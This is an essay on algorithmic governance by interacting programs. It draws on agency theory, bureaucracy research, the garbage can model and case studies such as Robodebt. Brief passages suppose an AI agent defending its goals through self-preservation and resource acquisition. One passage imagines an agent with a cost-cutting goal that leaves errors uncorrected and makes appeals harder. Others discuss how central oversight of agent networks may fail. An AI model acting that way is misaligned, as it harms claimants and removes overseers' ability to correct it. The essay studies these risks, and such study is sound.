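# Algorithmic Governance Without a Single Agent: How Many Interacting Systems Can Make Decisions Together

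## What does it mean to decide without being a single agent?

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer systems to make or shape decisions that bind people, such as who receives a benefit or how much tax a household owes. These systems often consist of several programs that different teams built at different times. Like older institutions such as ministries, courts and markets, they produce results that no single person chose. AI systems can now do much of this work, which raises the question of whether many specialised systems could govern together without becoming one agent with goals of its own.

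In an invented example, a woman's claim for a welfare benefit passes through five programs. One checks her identity, and another looks up her income in the tax office's records. A fraud scorer then rates the claim from 0 to 100. An award calculator starts from 800 euros a month and subtracts half of her income, and a letter program writes to her. The ministry wrote a rule that combines the results. Under this rule, she is paid if the identity check succeeds, the fraud score is below 70 and the award is above zero. Otherwise, she is sent a refusal.

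The claimant correctly declares that she earns 400 euros a month, so she should receive 600. But the tax record still shows 1,900 euros from a job she left in the spring. The award calculator subtracts 950 from 800 and returns zero. The fraud scorer finds a gap of 1,500 euros between her declared and recorded income, and returns 82. The letter program then sends a refusal. Every program did its task correctly on the data it had, but none was tasked with refusing her claim. The refusal looks well supported because the claim fails two of the rule's three conditions, but both failures come from the same outdated tax record.

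### The basic terms

Each of the five programs is a *component*, one of the separate systems that together produce a decision. A component can be an AI model in a particular role or an office full of people. The ministry's rule is an *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns the components' separate judgements into one decision. A small change to this rule can change the decision. If it sent every claim with a score above 70 to a caseworker, the same five outputs would lead to an interview. *Coupling* is how strongly a change in one component changes the others. The income lookup is tightly coupled to the fraud scorer and the award calculator, but hardly coupled to the identity check.

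An *agent* is a system whose choices change with its circumstances in ways that serve a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test for this by asking whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch on the heater in a cold room even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes the thermostat for the same reason. The award calculator is not an agent either. If most refused claimants began to appeal and win, so that each refusal cost the ministry more than it saved, the calculator would still subtract half the income from 800.

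Kenton and colleagues argue, however, that the thermostat *together with* the process that created it does pass the test, because its designers would probably have built a different thermostat had they known about the altered heater. They treat most AI systems trained by trial and error the same way. The finished system, which no longer learns, generally fails the test, while the training process passes. By this reasoning, the five programs may contain no agent, but the programs plus the ministry that commissions and rewrites them may well be one. Whether a system can be said to have no goals therefore depends on what is counted as part of it.

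Other scholars treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, directing itself at goals, forming expectations, selecting behaviour, planning, learning from results and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has these capacities only to a low degree, but they see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a sort. The graded view is useful for systems with many parts, because such a system could become more like an agent over several years without becoming one on any particular day.

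A *collective agent* is a group that itself behaves as an agent, with goals that may differ from its members' goals. Philosophers also call this a "group agent", and their usual examples are firms, courts and states. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that any agent, whether a person, a robot or a company, must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike produce a joint effect, but on List's account only the individual workers are agents. The five programs also produce a joint effect, and so far nothing in the story suggests that the chain as a whole has goals of its own. It is harder to test whether a more complex group is an agent.

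A *base model* is the trained model that runs inside one or more components. If the ministry replaced both its fraud scorer and its letter program with AI, both could use the same base model with different instructions. By itself, such a model only maps an input to an output and keeps nothing afterwards. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) locates the agent in the larger system that runs the model in a loop, where it observes, acts and remembers. *Control* is people's ability to set what a system is for, see what it does, change it and stop it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, the ministry can switch off all five programs in a minute, but an official who opens the letter program's log may find only that the rule selected a refusal.

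### Decisions, goals and minds

When people talk about machines that decide, they often fail to distinguish between producing decisions, having goals and having a conscious mind. The five programs have neither goals nor conscious minds, and some lawyers would dispute that they even produce decisions.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed over whether the tax office had made a decision by sending a letter that the responsible official never read. Mr Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly 335,000 in interest, and had asked the office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a template letter system and did not read the letter it produced. The letter said the office would accept 839,115.43 dollars, interest included. Mr Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The office later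 maintained that it had never decided to waive anything, and two of the three judges agreed. In their view, a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the mental process was missing. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the idea of a decision as the product of a human mind was fast becoming out of date, and he asked instead whether the world at large would understand the office's act as a decision.

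Under the majority's test, the benefit claimant would have a refusal letter with no decision behind it, because no official reached a conclusion about the claim, unless a statute provided otherwise. Kerr pointed to one such statute, an Australian law on business names that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. His approach fits automated government better, and "decision" is used here in roughly his sense, to mean an output that in practice settles what a person gets, owes or may do.

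That still leaves open which output is the decision. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only a broad outline and said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that the score played a determining role, and that producing it was already an automated decision under EU data protection law. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the woman's protection. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing,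 and the bank could give her none because it did not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling helps where one component nearly always settles the outcome. It is harder to apply to the benefit claim, where the zero award and the fraud score were each enough for a refusal. The claim would still have been refused without either one, so each department could say that its own program made no difference. The income lookup two steps earlier did make a difference, although it produced no verdict. Lawmakers have begun to try to cover such contributions. Corrs' *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's guide to new Australian privacy rules, explains that from 10 December 2026 organisations must disclose certain uses of programs that make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It is uncertain how far back along a chain that phrase extends, and the OAIC,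 Australia's privacy regulator, asked for views on its meaning in the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026).

Having goals is also distinct from being conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that corporations and states are agents but tentatively argues that they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it feels like to be one. Other philosophers disagree. Chai and Railton likewise credit AI agents with some agency but see little reason at present to think that they have experiences. The dispute can stay open, because a firm that pursues profit will raise its prices when it can, whether or not it feels anything. The questions that matter for algorithmic governance are whether a system produces decisions and whether it has goals.

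### Four ways to arrange the parts

The same five tasks could sit inside quite different structures, and the stale income record would fare differently in each.

The system described so far is a fixed pipeline of rules. Its designers settled the order of the steps and the response to every input before the first claim arrived. Foster contrasts this with an agent: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise excludes fixed scripts that do not revise their behaviour as observations change. If the woman applies again next month, the pipeline will refuse her again, as it will everyone else whose record is out of date. But the mistake is easy to reproduce, and if a clerk corrects the record and reruns the claim, the result will be 600 euros.

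In a hierarchy, an *orchestrator* splits the task, hands out the parts and assembles the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. The orchestrator sends one AI agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends with code, then writes the summary itself. Several AI agents that exchange messages or share an environment form a *multi-agent system*. An orchestrator in charge of the benefit claim could notice the gap of 1,500 euros and send a component to ask for a payslip, even if nobody had written that step into the sequence beforehand. Whether it would do so depends on its instructions. If they were to clear the backlog by Friday, it might well accept the tax record, since payslips take two weeks to arrive. The ministry could then change how every claim is treated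 by changing those instructions.

A market or a network of peers has no component that assigns the work. Several services might compete to supply income figures, and the award calculator would buy from one of them. If one service used employers' payroll data, it would report 400 euros, and anyone with a reason to compare that figure with the tax record would notice the conflict. A market that rewarded accuracy would create such a reason, but if it rewarded only low prices, a service might also sell the stale figure to the housing office and a bank, and none of the buyers would be responsible for recalling it. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents in such networks could borrow or buy each other's skills without a central orchestrator. They also warn of a "problem of many hands", in which so many participants contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them accountable.

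The remaining possibility is one agent with internal parts. Its diagram might show the same five boxes as the pipeline or the hierarchy, but a single goal governs what all the boxes do. If the goal were to pay people what the law entitles them to, the agent would trace the wrong figure to its source and change how every part treated tax data. If the goal were to keep spending down, it would have a reason to leave the stale record alone, and perhaps to make the letter harder to appeal. Counting the parts cannot rule out this arrangement. Kenton and colleagues observe that AI developers already build systems from components that are not agents, such as one that acts and one that learns, and that goal-directed behaviour emerges from the combination.

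Real systems mix these forms. One stage of a pipeline might contain an orchestrator with its own helpers, and a market might consist of firms that are each a collective agent. Tomašev and colleagues draw a related distinction between groups that act as coherent entities, such as corporations, and systems like financial markets, where participants follow their own incentives and prices combine the results. They expect AI agents to form both kinds.

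### Work and division

One question about governing through many systems without a single agent is whether they can handle unusual claims, detect outdated records and reconcile components that disagree. Tomašev and colleagues are optimistic about the abilities of such systems, though not about their safety. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task humans routinely do) may first appear across a network of narrower agents, and they cite Eric Drexler's proposal to get advanced AI from many bounded services as a precedent.

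The other question is whether the system stays divided while it does the work. The fixed pipeline stays divided easily, but it cannot correct its own mistake. Obvious remedies include adding an orchestrator that has access to the whole claim, or letting the components share information and adjust to one another. These changes also give the system more of what List requires of an agent, namely a common picture of how things are and a capacity to act on it. They need not give it the other thing an agent needs, a goal that belongs to the whole. So we cannot infer that a system has stayed divided because it does the work well, and knowing that its parts are separate reveals little about how well they perform together.

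Whether a system is a single agent affects how people can control it. People can set a single agent's goals in one place, but the agent may defend those goals, because continuing to run and gathering resources help it achieve almost any aim. Kenton and colleagues list self-preservation among the dangers that make agents worth detecting. A divided system may have no goals to defend, but it may also have no place where anyone can set them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that developers designed most current safety methods for a single powerful system, and that central oversight of a large network may be impossible. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the resulting gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. An auditor could test the five programs in the benefit claim one at a time, find that each met its specification, and still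 miss the wrongful refusal.

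## How do ordinary bureaucracies reach decisions that nobody made alone?

Before governments had computers, a claimant could receive a refusal that no official had chosen. One clerk recorded her income, another applied the scale of benefits, a third signed the letter, and all of them followed instructions. Scholars of organisations have spent a century explaining how offices like this reach decisions. Much of what they found also describes the five programs in the benefit claim, though some of it applies only to offices staffed by people.

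### Offices, files and premises

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922). Written rules define each office's duties, its powers and the superior who oversees it. Trained officials fill the offices but do not own them, and they keep a file on every case. When an official retires, the rules and files remain, so a successor can finish any open cases in much the same way. Weber wrote that bureaucracy surpasses older kinds of administration in speed and precision, as machines surpass handwork.

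Weber's rules allow one official to replace another. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later helped to found AI research, explained in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) how the work of many officials becomes a single decision. A decision follows from premises, some about the facts and some about what is worth pursuing. Nobody has the time or knowledge to work out every premise alone, so people in organisations take most of them from colleagues, manuals, training and orders. Simon quoted a naval administrator's account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The naval staff said what speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Constructors sketched possible ships and estimated their size and cost, specialists in engines and weapons pressed for their own requirements, and the staff revised their wishes to fit what was feasible. The person who approved the final drawings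 had supplied few of the premises behind them.

A caseworker who signed the benefit refusal by hand would be in the same position. The income figure would come from the tax office, the formula from the law and the fraud threshold of 70 from the ministry. Anyone who changed one of these could change the decision without speaking to the caseworker. This arrangement lets leaders direct thousands of officials they never meet, but it also means one outdated tax record can settle a case.

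### Goals that stay in conflict

Simon's officials might still all serve one purpose, an assumption Richard Cyert and James March dropped in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In a typical firm, the sales department wants full warehouses so that no customer waits, the factory wants steady production, and the finance department wants little money tied up in stock. Cyert and March argued that firms rarely calculate trade-offs between such goals. Instead, firms set an acceptable level for each goal and attend to whichever has fallen below it. If customers complain, managers rush out deliveries. If overtime costs then climb, they smooth production again, and the complaints may return. Cyert and March called this partial settlement the "quasi-resolution of conflict", because the departments still disagree, and they called the habit of taking problems in turn "sequential attention to goals".

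Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied these ideas to governments. He noted that the US Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first defence budget even though it gave the service about 4% more money. The budget also cut the Air Force's share of total military spending, which was one of the levels the service defended. The protest would have baffled an observer who assumed that the Air Force simply wanted more money.

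Charles Lindblom, another American political scientist, asked how separate agencies could produce tolerable policy without anyone coordinating them. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) and *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), he described a process of mutual adjustment. Each agency makes small changes to its existing policy, sees who objects, and then bargains or adapts. For example, a roads department planning a route through a wetland need not have studied fish, because a fisheries office will object and the planners will probably move the road. Lindblom thought that such a system could take more values into account than any central planner, provided that every important interest had a watchdog somewhere. The benefit claim does not meet this demanding condition, because no program has the task of flagging a claimant's record when it is wrong, so the other programs have nothing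 to adjust to. Lindblom later argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in this kind of bargaining.

### Routines in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Allison proposed reading each side's moves as the outputs of large organisations following standard procedures, whereas most analysts explained them as the choices of a single rational player. On Allison's view, the best predictor of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today, and leaders mostly choose among existing routines.

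Allison's best example is a limited air strike that disappeared as an option during the Cuban missile crisis. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured a "surgical" strike that would destroy little besides the missiles. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for attacking Cuba. Its planners classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that destroying them would take extensive bombing, with as many as five hundred sorties. When Kennedy asked again for a limited strike, a general told him that it could not be more than 90% effective. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, partly for this reason and partly because a surprise attack seemed immoral. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that crews would need six days to move and reassemble the missiles, and the limited strike became an option again. On Allison's telling, the "mobile" label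 and a standard planning method had removed the option without anyone deciding to withhold it from the president.

Soviet behaviour also fits the pattern. An American analyst noticed that the air-defence sites in Cuba formed the same trapezoid that protected strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that the Soviets shipped the missiles in extreme secrecy but then left them in view of American spy planes, because crews did not camouflage them at home.

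Allison also used routines to explain why a plane did not photograph the missiles until 14 October. A secret agent's sighting took days to reach Washington, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. But routines do not explain the whole delay. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), which draws on records declassified later, gives more weight to a meeting on 10 September. The secretary of state and the national security adviser feared the uproar if Cuba's defences shot down a plane, and they pressed the CIA to accept flights that kept mostly to the edges of the island. The restriction lasted five weeks, though nobody put it in writing or took responsibility for it. The CIA stopped requesting flights that it expected the White House to turn down, so Kennedy could claim to have approved every request he received. When the CIA's director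 complained on 4 October, the officials present argued about whether any restriction existed.

Historians have attacked Allison's wider argument, which he expanded into a famous book. Holland's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard* cites Barton Bernstein's charge that the models at times stand in for missing evidence. Explaining a decision by pointing to "the system" can carry the same risk. It took documents to show that the photo gap came from particular people's fears as well as from procedure.

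Allison wrote that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organisations. He quoted Franklin Roosevelt, who compared changing the Navy to punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and then finding it just as it was before.

### The garbage can as an algorithm

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations in which even the routines are unclear. Members of these "organised anarchies" have vague or inconsistent goals, do not really understand how their work produces results, and drift in and out of decisions. The paper's main example is the university.

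"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes four streams that flow through some organisations more or less independently. Problems arrive from inside and outside. Solutions often arrive before anyone has a use for them. Someone who has bought a computer, for example, will look for things to do with it. Participants come and go as their other duties allow. The fourth stream consists of occasions when the organisation must choose something, such as whom to hire or how to spend a budget. The paper compares each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

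Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer program with 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 participants. A run lasts 20 periods. In each of the first ten, one new choice and two new problems appear. The stream of solutions shrinks to a single number, 0.6, which is the fraction of people's effort that does any good. In every period, the program then takes four steps:

1. It attaches each unsolved problem to one open choice. Among the choices that the problem is allowed to reach, it picks the one that seems closest to being made.
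2. It sends each participant to one choice by the same test.
3. It multiplies the participants' effort by 0.6 and adds the result to the effort already spent on that choice.
4. It makes any choice on which people have spent at least as much effort as the attached problems require. Those problems are then solved.

An invented example shows how a choice can go through without solving anything. A university is choosing a dean, and four problems have become attached to the appointment, including a quarrel over workloads and a gap in the budget. Each problem needs 2.2 units of effort, so the choice needs 8.8. All ten participants work on it for one period, each supplying 0.55 units, of which 60% counts. Together they contribute 3.3 units, which leaves them 5.5 short. Meanwhile, a planning committee has opened with one problem attached, so it needs only 2.2 units. The committee now looks closer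 to a decision, so the program moves all four problems there, still unsolved. The appointment now requires no effort, so the 3.3 units already contributed are enough to complete it.

Cohen and colleagues described three ways an organization can reach a decision. In a decision by *flight*, people decide only after the problems attached to a choice have moved to another one. In a decision by *oversight*, people choose quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. Only a decision by *resolution* solves the problems that came with it.

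They ran the program 324 times, using 81 kinds of organisation and four orders of arrival. The organisations differed in which problems could reach which choices, who could take part in them, how energy was spread among the participants and how much effort each problem needed. On average, 1.0 of the 10 choices remained unmade at the end of a run, but 12.3 of the 20 problems remained unsolved. Lack of effort cannot fully explain this, because every run supplied 66 units of useful effort in total, and under the lightest load the 20 problems needed only 22.

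The share of choices that solved any problem depended heavily on the rules of access:

| Effort needed per problem | Any problem can reach any choice | Hierarchy of access | Each problem can reach one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1.1) | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate (2.2) | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| Heavy (3.3) | 35% | 23% | 50% |
| All runs | 26% | 37% | 58% |

Specialised access worked best by this measure because problems had no other choice to move to. However, problems waited longer to be taken up, and decisions usually took longer as well. The worst combination let any problem reach any choice while giving each choice to a single specialist. Such an organisation made nearly all its decisions with little effort but solved almost nothing, so it would look excellent to someone who counted only completed decisions.

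In organisations with a hierarchy, flight or oversight accounted for 86% of the important choices that arrived early, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues link this result to how important choices in complex organisations often seem to just happen.

These percentages may be unreliable because the original code had faults in how it distinguished the three styles, but the count of unsolved problems does not depend on that distinction. *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a later reconstruction of the model in an online simulation library, also found that most decisions solved no problem. In this version, members could also pass difficult problems to colleagues, and selfish habits such as buck-passing and delay did not always harm the organisation.

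A harder objection is that the result follows from the assumptions. In *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020) note the complaint that the garbage can is a metaphor rather than a model, and rebuild it as a set of queues that meet at random. Such simulations cannot show how often real ministries decide without solving anything, but there is some evidence that people behave as the model assumes. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi put human subjects in the same situation and found that their most common strategy matched the one in the original model.

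The model suggests that counting closed cases is not enough to judge how well algorithmic governance works. If AI agents each picked whichever open task looked nearest to completion, they would be following almost the same rule as the participants in Cohen and colleagues' model. Their records could show thousands of closed cases while an outdated tax record that caused many of them moved from one queue to the next, uncorrected.

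### What carries over to software

Division of labour carries over most easily from bureaucracies to programs. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that a person can attend to only one thing at a time, whereas an organisation can give each part of a problem to a different person. The organisation can therefore process more than any of its members, and the members can become experts. The same is true of programs, but for both programs and people it works only if the problem divides cleanly, a condition Simon explored in his work on nearly separable systems. The benefit claim did not divide cleanly, because two of the programs relied on the same tax record.

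Standard procedures also carry over to algorithmic systems, along with their weakness. Allison observed that a good routine gives better results on average than treating each case afresh, but handles unusual cases badly. A program applies its routine even more uniformly than a clerk does. Bendor and Hammond argue that following fixed rules does not always make an organisation predictable, as Allison had assumed. They imagine an agency that uses a fixed formula to turn each decision, x, into the next, 3.7 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, the sequence runs 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, and it never settles down. It looks random, although no chance is involved. Large rulebooks can also make decisions hard to predict, because several rules may fit one case and even a lawyer who knows them all may not foresee which one a judge will apply. Publishing an algorithm's rules therefore does not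 guarantee that people can tell what it will do to them.

In software, the counterpart of Weber's file is the log, which can record every input and output at almost no cost and is more complete than the records most clerks keep. But like the records of 1962, a log would show that Kennedy approved every flight the CIA requested and omit the flights the CIA had learned not to request.

### What a staff has that copies of a model may lack

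Weber's official applies rules, but the rules often leave much to the official's judgement. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have too many cases, too little time and instructions that do not fit every person, so they decide for themselves whom to help first, whom to believe and what to overlook. Lipsky argued that these choices together are the policy that citizens experience. A caseworker who saw a gap of 1,500 euros in the benefit claim might ring the former employer, even if no rule mentions doing so.

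Discretion also harms some people. Lipsky's workers rationed their help by making people wait, favoured clients who were likely to succeed and fell back on stereotypes when they were tired. A program that treats every claimant alike removes some of that unfairness, which is one reason governments have automated welfare decisions. It also removes the phone call, unless somebody designs a replacement. An AI agent could now make that call, but the ministry would have to decide how far the agent may depart from the rule, which it could leave vague with human caseworkers.

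Officials can also refuse an order, resign or tell a newspaper. How much this protects the public is debatable. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber said that a civil servant who thinks an order is wrong should object but, if the superior insists, carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. Most officials probably do this most of the time. Still, a leader who wants something plainly unlawful has to find people willing to do each step, and any of them may expose it. Developers can train a model that does officials' work to refuse such orders or raise the alarm. But if every office uses the same model, the leader faces one set of trained dispositions instead of thousands of separate consciences, and whoever can retrain the model can change how it behaves in every office at once.

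The same repetition affects ordinary mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each overlook one wrongful refusal in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will overlook the same one only once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one base model, given the same file and similar instructions, may well overlook the same refusals, so the last four checks would add almost nothing and nearly one wrongful refusal in ten would still get through. Real staffs fall somewhere in between, because offices recruit similar people and train them alike. But Knudsen and colleagues found that diverse behaviour, while it helped their subjects coordinate under uncertainty, hindered the group from learning together.

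### Bureaucracies and markets as artificial intelligences

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that machines, bureaucracies and markets are all inventions for processing more information than a single mind can handle. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs (entries on forms for a bureaucracy, prices for a market, bits for a machine) and then looks for patterns in them. As a result, all three miss whatever their inputs leave out and lack common sense, and the people they affect often cannot see why they produced a given result. Societies have lived with such systems for centuries and have set up audits, inspections and courts to restrain them.

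Engineers usually test a machine once and then approve it, but Danzig thinks that AI systems which keep changing should be treated like junior officials, with probation, supervision and regular audits. Those that do well would get wider duties, and those that do not would be removed. The advice is sensible, but it relies on a stability that people have and base models lack. A clerk's good record is evidence of how the clerk will work next month, because the clerk will be much the same person. A developer can replace a base model overnight, and every component that uses it then has a record earned with a different model. Danzig also warns that there will be less time to adjust to AI than there was for bureaucracies and markets, whose controls developed alongside them over centuries.

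*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the large models behind chatbots to prices and government statistics. A price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and government statistics compress a population into categories. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model does something similar with the text people have written. All of these summaries are useful, but they lose information. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where problems were growing. Large models tend to be least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data, so they are more likely to make mistakes about claimants in unusual circumstances. To counter this, Farrell and colleagues suggest letting models with different perspectives debate one another.

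Their article also gives a good reason not to press the analogy too far. Markets and bureaucracies work, they argue, only because the people inside them can notice that the world has changed, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. In early 2025 they judged that AI systems were very far from being able to do this. Their judgement about revising beliefs is already dated, since AI agents now investigate problems and correct their own mistakes over long tasks, but their point about goals has held up better. When a ministry's categories stop fitting people's lives, someone in it, or someone it has harmed, eventually says that it should pursue a different goal. If AI agents replaced the officials, either people would have to keep that role or the agents would have to take it over, in which case the agents would be choosing goals for the system they belong to.

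## What happened when governments automated their decisions step by step?

Governments began to take officials out of routine decisions in the 1960s, long before AI agents could do the work. They usually automated one step at a time, and few of the steps looked important on their own. Two of the resulting systems, in Australia and the Netherlands, harmed hundreds of thousands of people between them.

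### From the counter to the server room

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how the Netherlands automated decisions about student grants and speeding fines. The officials who first handed out grants were street-level bureaucrats in Lipsky's sense. They knew many of the students and could decide almost as they liked. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

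Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. The printed letters needed standard categories, which fixed what officials had to ask. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996, the agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which even the clerks who typed in forms began to disappear, because students increasingly entered their own data and the agency linked its computers to those of the tax authority and the municipalities.

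| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store data | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone complains |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Boundaries with other organisations | Strict | Strict | Fluid |

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign was missing. Then cameras began to detect most speeding, and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines. A new law also ended reductions for missing signs.

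Bovens and Zouridis thought that discretion had passed to the people who turn laws into code, because they must settle what every vague term means. Designers at the student grants agency, for example, programmed a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every case, not just one caseworker's files. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to review how laws were turned into code, agencies to publish their decision trees, and hardship clauses to let people raise facts that the program did not account for.

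They also cited research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of a case, because officials relied on it too heavily. An agency that automates step by step spends years using systems that cover only part of a case.

Two decades later, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied how such agencies work from the inside in Denmark, using 60 interviews, 159 documents and 13 sets of observations. Their study covered illness benefits, support for people returning to work, farm subsidies and property valuation. Computers made 70–80% of the decisions without human involvement in every area except return-to-work support, where all cases went through a caseworker.

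The outcomes often depended on what Roehl and Crompvoets call "petite decisions", small technical changes elsewhere in a network of linked systems. Danish municipalities reimburse illness benefits based partly on a person's salary, and they receive the salary data automatically from the tax authorities. The tax authorities sometimes change the codes for different types of salary without clear warning. The figures may then be missing or wrong, and the municipality's system may decide a claim incorrectly. Nobody at the tax office decided anything about the sick employee, yet the municipality is legally responsible for the result. Only the farm subsidy agency had reorganised itself to cope with such changes, by putting lawyers, caseworkers and programmers in the same teams, and it still struggled.

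Many managers did not know that they were responsible for the automated decisions and assumed that an IT unit was. One asked whether managers had to oversee them at all. Managers could easily see how many cases the system had closed, but not whether it had closed them correctly. Property valuation had the most thorough check, a program that compares every valuation with others in the same district before it becomes final. The four cases show that agencies in one of the world's most digitised governments had trouble finding out how often their automated systems made mistakes, but they are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

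### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits that it thought it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked. With the collection stage added, the chain had six steps:

1. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over the year.
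2. DHS obtained these totals for people who had received benefits.
3. A program divided each total by 26 and compared the average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings.
5. If they could not, DHS recalculated the benefit from the average and demanded the difference.
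6. Debt collectors pursued some of those who did not pay, and DHS could take the money from their tax refunds.

The error entered at the third step. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing while on benefits, and her employer correctly reports 13,000 dollars to the tax office. The program divides 13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned 500 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

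The size of her supposed debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified example, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. Someone who earned 500 dollars would receive 600 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 400 dollars. The program therefore calculates that DHS overpaid her by 200 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 2,600 dollars in all. With the 10% recovery fee that DHS added to many debts, her bill would be 2,860 dollars, even though she owes nothing.

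Averaging could also miss real debts. If the same woman had hidden her wages and claimed the full benefit while she was working, she would have been entitled to only 150 dollars a fortnight. DHS would have overpaid her by 450 dollars each fortnight, but the program would have found only 200. The benefit depended on when somebody earned the money, which an annual total cannot show.

Compliance officers previously handled such discrepancies by hand and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients were the only check on the average. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, quotes the criticism that the scheme shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the agency to the people it pursued. Recipients might need payslips from as far back as 2010, and some had moved and never saw the letter. Failing to reply counted against them, and the debt collectors, who came last in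 the process, had no reason to recalculate the amount.

The checks outside the chain failed too. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. In March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved the proposal, which did not mention averaging or the legal problem. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, after officials had withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice. Some tribunal members rejected averaged debts, but the tribunal did not publish its first-instance decisions, and DHS treated each one as an isolated case. Averaging ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law.

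The first round of matching alone produced 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the inquiry text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected.

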